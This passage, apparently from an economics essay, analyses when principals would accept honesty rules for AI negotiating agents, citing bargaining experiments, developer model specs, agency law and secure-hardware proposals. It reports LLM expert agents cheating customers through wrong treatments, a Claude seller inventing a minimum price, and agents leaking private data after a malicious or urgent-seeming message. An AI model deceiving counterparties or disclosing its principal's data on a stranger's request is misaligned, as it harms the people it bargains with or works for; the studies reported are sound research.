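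The second part seems too strong. If the other two agents bid their values, any bid above 65 would have won the item for 65, so Llama 3.1 8B's inaccurate bids cost its principal nothing. By contrast, under the no-exit contract for the machine, a buyer who values it at $90,000 but reports $75,000 would lose $1,125 on average, even if the seller is honest. A test using that contract would reveal much more about interim incentives, because it would show whether agents notice when a false report costs money.

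The experiment has other limits. Both models are small and well behind the best current ones. A programming error caused some of Llama 4 Scout's bids to be misread in the first run, and Albayaydh and Zhao fixed it and reran the auction. In their third task, three agents had to divide up work, and they reached agreement in one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao describe some of their negotiations as "verified", but their software checked the format and order of messages and couldn't check whether an agent's stated value was true.

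### When a rule blocks only one kind of lie

A mechanic knows what is wrong with a car and the owner doesn't, so the mechanic can do a cheap repair that fails, do an expensive repair that wasn't needed, or charge for work he never did. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated markets like this, each with four experts and four customers, all played by GPT-5.1. Customers were equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and solving either was worth $10 to them. The major treatment cost the expert $6 and solved both problems, while the minor one cost $2 and solved only the small one. A customer who stayed out of the market got $1.60.

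In some markets, a verifiability rule made experts charge for the treatment they provided. This prevented false bills, but experts could still choose the wrong treatment. In theory, they would have no reason to, because they would add the same markup to both treatments, and customers would look for equal markups.

In the 200 one-off markets with this rule, that didn't happen. Experts given no particular objective charged about $4 for the minor treatment and $7 for the major one. They earned $2 on the minor treatment and $1 on the major one, so they had a financial incentive to undertreat. Customers could then expect to earn only about $1, less than by staying away, but all of them came. Experts told to maximize their own payoff charged about $5 and $9, which gave the equal markups recommended in theory, and no customers came. Cheating was widespread among both groups of experts. Every customer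 came in other one-off markets, where a liability rule required experts to solve the problem.

Repeating the market for 16 rounds attracted customers but didn't make the experts honest. For experts without a set objective, verifiability even reduced the combined earnings of experts and customers, from $322 to $242 when customers could recognize individual experts and from $234 to $129 when they couldn't. Experts who could no longer overcharge tended to set higher prices and kept giving the wrong treatment. Instructions to care only about fairness, or to maximize the combined payoff of expert and customer, nearly eliminated undertreatment.

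This study gives reason to be wary of narrow honesty rules. If the buyer of the machine has to prove the size of his order but not the prices in his other offers, his agent may bluff about those prices. The study doesn't measure the gain from enforced honesty before the parties know their own values, or the incentive to hide a reservation price afterward, because the expert's secret is a fact about the customer's problem, not about the expert's own values.

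### Agents that bargain badly

The theory assumes that principals or their agents know their own interests, guard their secrets and draw sensible conclusions from what the other side does. AI agents don't always do this. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining tests, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price worse than no deal in 8.9% of negotiations when it knew only its own value, but never when it knew both values. The theory leaves out this benefit of disclosure because a rational bargainer doesn't need to know the other side's value to avoid a loss.

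Other agents close nearly every deal but get almost nothing from it. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, buy a product from a seller that always used Gemini 3 Flash. The seller opened above the most the buyer could pay, and the talks lasted up to ten rounds. Nearly all of them ended in a deal, typically at a price close to the buyer's limit. Telling the models to advocate harder for the user raised GPT-5.4's share of the gains by 12 percentage points, the largest increase of any model, but its share was still far from an equal split.

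A principal with such an agent should welcome enforced honesty with an equal split, even if he is a high-gain type. If the machine is worth $100,000 to the workshop owner and his agent always ends up paying close to that, he expects to gain almost nothing without the rule and $25,000 with it. The seller would object. An agent that leaks its principal's value would have a similar effect, because the rule would have no secret left to expose. Microsoft reports that in an earlier test, one malicious message spread through a network of agents and led them to disclose private data.

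The principal may not know how good his agent is, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 53% of the gain as a buyer in the grocery test, where it played against a copy of itself and both sides named prices at the same time. In Microsoft's test, it got almost nothing. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found large differences in the deals that models got for their users, and some agents overspent or agreed to unreasonable terms. A principal who is confident of having the stronger agent has a reason to refuse an equal split on Monday, before he knows what the deal is worth to him.

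## Who will adopt honesty standards for AI agents, and at what stage?

If a platform asks principals to accept an honesty rule one deal at a time, those with the most to gain from a deal will probably refuse. In the machine sale, with an equal split under the rule and sealed offers without it, these are buyers with values above about $85,400 and sellers with costs below about $14,600. They have reason to refuse as long as the other side can't infer much from a refusal. A developer, platform or legislature that sets the rule before the deals arise will probably meet less resistance, because most principals won't yet know whether it will leave them worse off.

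A platform could test the first prediction by hiding refusals from the other side and later comparing the refusers' values with everyone else's. The prediction would be wrong if buyers with a value of $100,000 refused no more often than buyers with a value of $50,000. The second prediction would be wrong if firms objected as often to a rule starting next year as to the same rule applied to their current deal.

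### A rule that covers several deals

A firm that negotiates often is usually at both stages at once, because it knows what today's deal is worth to it but not what next month's will be. To decide whether to support a rule that covers both deals, the firm must weigh a known loss on today's deal against an expected gain on next month's.

The buyer who values the machine at $100,000 today is the hardest to win over. Enforced honesty with an equal split costs him $3,125 in this deal (1/32 of $100,000). In each later deal, he expects $8,333 under the rule and $7,031 from sealed offers, so the rule gains him $1,302 (5/384 of $100,000). Two later deals gain him $2,604, which doesn't cover his loss, but three gain him $3,906, so a rule that covers today's deal and the next three leaves even this buyer $781 better off.

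Buyers with slightly lower values need fewer later deals to gain overall. The table shows the same calculation for all of them and for sellers with correspondingly low costs.

| Later deals covered | Buyers who object | Pairings in which somebody objects |
|---|---|---|
| none | above $85,400 | 27% |
| one | above $92,100 | 15% |
| two | above $97,900 | 4% |
| three | none | 0% |

These figures assume that a principal's values are independent across deals, that he meets a new counterparty each time, and that he doesn't mind waiting for the money. If later deals are uncertain, with a fixed chance of another after each one, the $100,000 buyer signs only if that chance is above about 71%. If verification costs each side $500 per deal, he needs five later deals instead of three.

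A platform can avoid the problem by starting the rule after all pending deals have closed. Nobody then has a known loss to recover, and a single later deal makes signing worthwhile. VITA's royalty policy was a little like this because it applied to future standards.

### What breaks the bundle

The bundling argument is weakest when an advantage lasts. If the workshop always values machines at $100,000, the owner loses $3,125 on every deal under the rule, and a longer contract only adds to his losses. Suppose instead that his value in each later deal has some chance of being the same as today's, and that otherwise he draws a new one. The rule helps him in later deals only if that chance is below 5/17, or about 29%. At 20%, he needs eight later deals to come out ahead. A workshop with efficient production lines tends to keep them, so values probably persist in many industries, and the bundling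 argument is weak there.

In the example above, a firm that always buys or always sells still benefits from the rule, because the rule helps both sides equally on average. A fixed role matters when one side controls the price. In the earlier case where the machine is worthless to the seller and she names the price, enforced honesty gains her $25,000 on average and costs the buyer $12,500. A firm that always buys loses more with every deal the rule covers, so it should object at every stage. A firm that buys half the time and sells half the time gains $6,250 per deal on average. But if it is buying today and values the machine at $100,000, it loses $50,000 now and needs more than eight later deals to come out ahead.

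Traders who regularly both buy and sell should therefore accept a mutual honesty rule more readily than shoppers who only buy from large retailers. If shoppers supported the rule as strongly as traders, knowing that the retailer would still set the price, something other than expected profit would explain their choice.

Making few deals is an obvious problem for an owner who buys a milling machine once every ten years. He might still accept a general law that also covered his house purchase and insurance, if his position in those deals had little to do with how much he valued the machine.

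The bundle also has to be binding, because a buyer who can cancel before each deal will stay in when his value is moderate and leave when it is high. The contract then becomes a series of separate opt-ins again.

### Who joins first

If the rule is voluntary and checks are free, principals with low or middling gains are likely to join first. Buyers at $50,000 gain the most from the rule and buyers near zero gain almost nothing, so support should be strongest in the middle. As they join, those who stay out should look increasingly suspicious.

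Sellers' suspicion of buyers who haven't signed may grow slowly at first. Suppose only some buyers read the platform's offer, regardless of their values, and those who read it sign unless their value is above $85,400. When 10% read it, 16% of the buyers who haven't signed are high-value, compared with 15% of all buyers, so a seller learns almost nothing from the fact that a buyer hasn't signed. When half read it, the share is 26%. When 90% read it, the share is 63%, and a sensible seller will raise her price. At some point high-value buyers do better by signing, as they did in the ratification vote, where refusing revealed their high values. They should be the last to join, and the last stage of adoption could be quick.

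This pattern would not hold if high-value buyers joined early, or if sellers kept quoting outsiders the same prices after nearly everyone else had joined. In some settings it shouldn't appear at all. If checks cost money whether or not a sale follows, low-gain principals stay out too. If the seller names the price, low-value buyers gain nothing by proving exactly what the machine is worth to them. In the cartel and lawsuit examples, those who refuse have a good alternative to the agreement, and the other side has reason to back off.

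With AI agents, a principal may also refuse the honesty rule because he thinks his agent is the better negotiator. One with a poor agent may accept the rule whatever the deal is worth to him. A seller who assumed that every buyer who refused placed a high value on the deal would therefore often be wrong.

### What developers' rules require

The honesty rules that AI developers write for their own models are the closest to the Monday stage, because they exist before any particular deal. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it wants Claude to be helpful to those it works for while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote much of the document, list honesty as part of being "broadly ethical". Claude should also be courteous to AI agents it isn't working for, according to a line reproduced in *Claude's Constitution is an excellent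 guide for humans too*.

A requirement to avoid deception is closer to a ban on false statements than to a duty to disclose, so an agent could satisfy it by declining to discuss its principal's reservation price. Publishing a standard also does not guarantee that agents will follow it. In the grocery test, the Claude Opus 4.7 seller invented a minimum price for a loaf of bread.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. It set a "chain of command" in which the platform's instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's. In one of its examples, a seller's assistant is asked about a competitor's product, declines to answer, and offers to describe the seller's own products. OpenAI approved of that answer, which withholds information without lying. The mildest honesty rule also permits this.

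Neither document gives the other side in a negotiation much to rely on. The other side may not know which model an agent runs on or what instructions the deploying company has added. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the firms that train the model, host it and build the agent all shape what the agent does, as does the user. A promise by one of these parties doesn't bind the others.

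### What protocols check

Agents from different companies connect through shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, links models to data and tools. Google's Agent2Agent and the Agent Communication Protocol from IBM's BeeAI project let agents communicate with each other. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) explains that these protocols specify how agents connect but not what happens once they do. They don't restrict the commercial use of data that agents collect or create a duty of loyalty to the user. Authorization, the check on what an agent may access, is still optional in the Model Context Protocol.

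Even the identity of the other side can be unclear, because agents today present their users' credentials and so look like the user to a bank or a merchant. Genasci Smith and colleagues want standard credentials that would let a counterparty confirm who the user is, who deployed the agent, and what the user has authorized it to do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 and asked in the initiative's first concept paper whether existing identity standards could cover autonomous agents.

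Such credentials would make an honesty rule easier to enforce, because a platform could trace a lie to somebody, but they wouldn't show whether a statement about a principal's value was true. Even proof of a spending limit would show only the limit the workshop owner had given his agent, which may be much less than the machine is worth to him.

### What the law requires

American agency law, which governs people who act on another's behalf, already limits what a human negotiator may do for a client. According to Cheong and colleagues' summary of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard guide to that law, an agent owes the principal loyalty and confidentiality and must obey lawful instructions. An agent who commits fraud or misrepresentation is personally liable to the person harmed, even when acting within their authority, and the principal may be liable too.

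Third parties have further protections. Riedl and Desai explain that an agent who hides that they represent someone else can be personally responsible for the contract. The other side can also sue a human agent who exceeds their authority. These rules encourage honesty about whom an agent represents and what they are authorized to do, but they don't oblige anyone to reveal a reservation price.

Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so agency law doesn't automatically impose duties on AI agents, though it can serve as a template for new ones. Riedl and Desai see a particular gap before a transaction reaches an online checkout, which requires an identity and a means of payment. Before that point, an agent can make promises, and its principal may have told it to lie about whom it represents. The principal can then back out if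 the deal turns bad.

Consumer law might cover some of this conduct. Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the US Federal Trade Commission act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The AI cases that Genasci Smith and colleagues describe involve companies, such as DoNotPay with its AI lawyer, that exaggerated what their products could do. It is still unclear how the commission would treat an agent that misleads someone in a negotiation.

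The AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, would require agent providers to register with the commission and forbid agents from benefiting the provider at the user's expense. The second provision covers only an agent's faithfulness to its own user, and a perfectly faithful agent might still bluff the other party. A general legal duty to disclose private values therefore seems unlikely in the United States soon, and a platform seems more likely to try one first.

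### One honest agent is not enough

A developer that sets an honesty rule early can still put its customers at a disadvantage, because the rule covers only its own agents. Suppose the workshop owner's agent always bids his full value, and the seller knows this but can still bluff. Her best ask becomes 2c/3 + 1/3, where c is her cost in units of $100,000. His expected gain falls from $7,031 to $3,704, and hers rises from $7,031 to $11,111.

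A ban on false statements would hurt a buyer less than a rule requiring full openness, since his agent could still open with a low bid. But customers who bargain mostly against other companies' agents would have a reason to avoid a developer whose policy is stricter than its competitors', even before they knew their own values. A developer could instead offer agents that are fully open only with equally open agents.

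*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyzes what such agents could achieve. Each principal learns their type and then submits a program. Whether the program discloses that type, and how it acts, can depend on the other side's program. If both programs are the intended ones, they disclose the principals' true types and carry out an agreed plan. If one side submits a different program, the other side's program withholds its principal's type and punishes that side.

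Their example is a dispute over territory. Country 2 could avoid a war by proving that its army is strong, but inspectors would also learn the army's weak point, which country 1 could then attack. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the countries fight. Country 2 can solve this problem by using a program that admits the inspectors only if country 1's program rules out such an attack.

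DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that these programs can support any achievable result in which every type does at least as well as under the worst punishment the others could impose. The result doesn't have to be incentive compatible, because the programs verify what each side discloses. This makes efficient trade possible even in cases that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers.

In the machine example, each owner could submit a program that splits the gain equally with a matching program and refuses to trade with any other. The $100,000 buyer submits the matching program because he expects $25,000 if he does and nothing if he doesn't. He would have refused the same split if refusing led to sealed offers, which were worth $28,125 to him. Owners who already know their values agree here because refusing leads to no trade, which is worse for them than sealed offers.

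The scheme is weakest at the same point, because a seller who refuses to trade with a nonmatching buyer also loses her own gain. Her threat works only if she can't override her program. The theory also doesn't single out an equal split. A buyer could submit a program that requires 70% of the gain for him, and two programs that each require a different split would never trade.

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are also fragile, since two companies could write different code for the same policy. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore design more tolerant programs, but in 2023 they described the necessary transparency and commitment as beyond current systems. Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, object that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. In their alternative, each agent announces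 what it plans to do, and the plans bind only if every agent then commits to them. If one declines, they all act freely. This avoids inspecting code, but if it were used for an honesty rule, agents would again vote between the rule and the status quo game, and high-gain types would again be tempted to reject the rule.

### Hardware that forgets

Some principals object to disclosure because the other side might use the information if the talks fail. An inventor who describes her idea to an investor can't take it back if he decides not to pay. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues propose in *NDAI Agreements* (2025) that the inventor and investor each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer designed so that even the computer's owner can't read what happens inside. The inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent. If the agents agree, the system releases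 the idea and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes the session.

Without such protection, the inventor in the model discloses nothing and develops the idea alone. Suppose the idea is worth $100,000 with an investor's help and $40,000 without. Inside the secure environment, the agents split the extra $60,000 equally, so she gets $70,000 and the investor gets $30,000.

Inventors decide whether to take part at the Friday stage, after learning what their ideas are worth. Even so, every inventor with something to sell wants to join, and those with the best ideas gain the most. An inventor who proves that her idea is valuable gets a higher price, because the other side also benefits from a valuable idea. The machine sale has the opposite pattern, since a buyer who proves that the machine is valuable to him has to pay more for it.

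*Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), a follow-up, explains that without the risk of theft, the inventor does best by having her agent disclose everything inside the environment. A workshop owner has no such reason to reveal his reservation price there. Deleting the session protects him if the talks fail, but he fears a higher price if they succeed. For a sale like his, secure hardware would need to come with a binding price formula and documents the agents could check.

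The hardware isn't perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, who would have to collude to steal it. Suppose each provider that joins a theft has a 50% chance of being detected, and the penalty is $10,000. By their formula, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $10,000. If three have to collude, the limit rises to $210,000, because each gets only a third of the value and there is a one-in-eight chance that all of them escape detection. Above the limit, the inventor discloses only part of the idea. The limit depends heavily on detection rates, which are hard to know in advance. Stephenson works for Pantera Capital, an investment firm.

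*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) extends the idea to agents that can commit to forget. This would let two companies disclose their values in one negotiation without worrying that the information would be used against them in the next. The bundling calculation avoided that worry by assuming the buyer faced a new seller each time. If the same seller returned and remembered the buyer's value, a single honest disclosure could cost the buyer money for years.

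Forgetting can also benefit the side that forgets. In one of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a shop faces the same customer on two days. His value for the product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and is the same on both days. If the shop remembers him, it charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 on the second if he bought and 0.3 if he didn't. A customer who values the product at 0.5 therefore doesn't buy on the first day, so that he gets the lower price on the second. The shop earns 0.45 on average over the two days. If it commits to forgetting him, it charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 on average.

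By the same arithmetic, though, the customer's expected benefit falls from 0.325 to 0.25, and the joint gain falls slightly, from 0.775 to 0.75. A platform shouldn't assume that both sides will welcome a commitment to forget, even before the customer knows his value.

Schlegel and Sun cite evidence that protected computing on Nvidia's Hopper chips slows AI models by at most about 7%, so the slowdown may be tolerable. They also list known attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or its pattern of memory access. Hardware also can't make a human negotiator forget what she saw before she handed the talks to an agent.

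### When the power to prove facts backfires

An agent that can prove facts may leave its own side worse off. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. The table shows what each gets.

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
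|---|---|---|
| Major attack | defender 0, attacker −2 | defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | defender 2, attacker 1 | defender 2, attacker 2 |
| No attack | defender 3, attacker 2 | defender 3, attacker 0 |

Without further information, the attacker does best with a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. The outcome changes if an AI knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly, and wants to help the defender. When the defender is strong, the AI proves it, and the attacker doesn't attack. But when the AI is silent, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −3.5.

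This is unraveling with a large penalty for those with bad news. Buyers as a group also lost from it in the earlier equal-split example, but much less.

Private advice can also backfire. In another of the games, a defender who doesn't know the state of the world avoids a risky guess, and the attacker's best response leaves her with a payoff of 3. If an AI will privately tell her the state, the attacker expects her to guess correctly and changes his move, which leaves her with 2. She still wants the information after he changes his move, because she would get only 1 without it.

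In both games, the defender could keep her original payoff if the AI committed to silence before learning the facts. After learning them, it would always have an incentive to reveal them when that helped. So before their agents learn the facts, principals in this position should want a rule that stops those agents from proving things, which is the opposite of an honesty mandate.

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang concluded instead that a party who can disclose evidence gains nothing from being able to commit in advance. Their result assumes that nobody gains by proving their exact type, but the strong defender does, so the two results are compatible. Mattsson and colleagues built their games to show that this harm is possible, so we can't tell from these examples how common it is. They are still a good reason for a platform to check who loses by staying silent before it gives every agent a way to certify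 documents.

### Does loyalty forbid an honest agent?

The most natural objection is that an agent should serve its principal. A lawyer who told the other side the lowest offer her client would accept could expect to lose the client and perhaps her license. On this view, a developer or platform that makes an AI agent disclose its principal's value turns the agent against the person it works for.

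Loyalty has never required an agent to do everything a principal might want. Human agents are required to obey only lawful instructions and are liable for their own misrepresentations. Riedl and Desai conclude that AI agents should likewise be loyal to their principals except where that would break the law. This justifies banning fraudulent statements, but not making an agent volunteer a reservation price or forbidding a bluff that the law allows.

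The duty of confidentiality bars an agent from disclosing a principal's information without authorization, but a principal who signs an honesty contract gives that authorization. In the machine sale, a loyal adviser would recommend signing on Monday because the contract raises the owner's expected gain by $1,302. Such disclosure is very different from a leak that gives the owners of the data nothing in return. For example, Cheong and colleagues describe AI agents that handed over 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after a stranger presented the request as urgent.

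The harder case comes on Friday, when the buyer whose value is $100,000 tells his agent to report a lower one. The agent's refusal is clearly against the buyer's interests at that point, but the contract was worth signing only because both agents would refuse such instructions. This argument is convincing for two firms that read the contract, but much less so for a consumer who clicked through a page of terms.

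A developer might also argue that AI agents owe no loyalty because they aren't agents in the legal sense. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents can't fulfill the duty, but observe that users expect an agent to act in their interest and keep their information confidential. Genasci Smith and colleagues want to place a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers instead. If Congress agreed, this defense would no longer work.

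The objection is strongest against rules that are hidden or one-sided. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that buys a phonograph from the more expensive of two sellers because that seller opposes animal cruelty, a cause the agent's training favors. The user pays more for a value that the developer chose. A developer that quietly made its agents bid their principals' full values would impose the same kind of loss on a larger scale, since its customers would earn about half as much against agents that could still bluff. A platform that takes a commission on completed sales also has its own reasons to favor full disclosure, and its users should know that.

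Support for the rule would depend on when users are asked to consent. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require informed consent for any use of a user's data beyond carrying out their instructions, and new approval before an agent takes some high-stakes actions. If a platform asked at the start of every negotiation for permission to disclose, users would decide after learning their own values, and those with the most to gain from a deal would often refuse. Asking once, when they open an account, would protect their right to refuse while most of them are still uncertain about which deals the rule would hurt.
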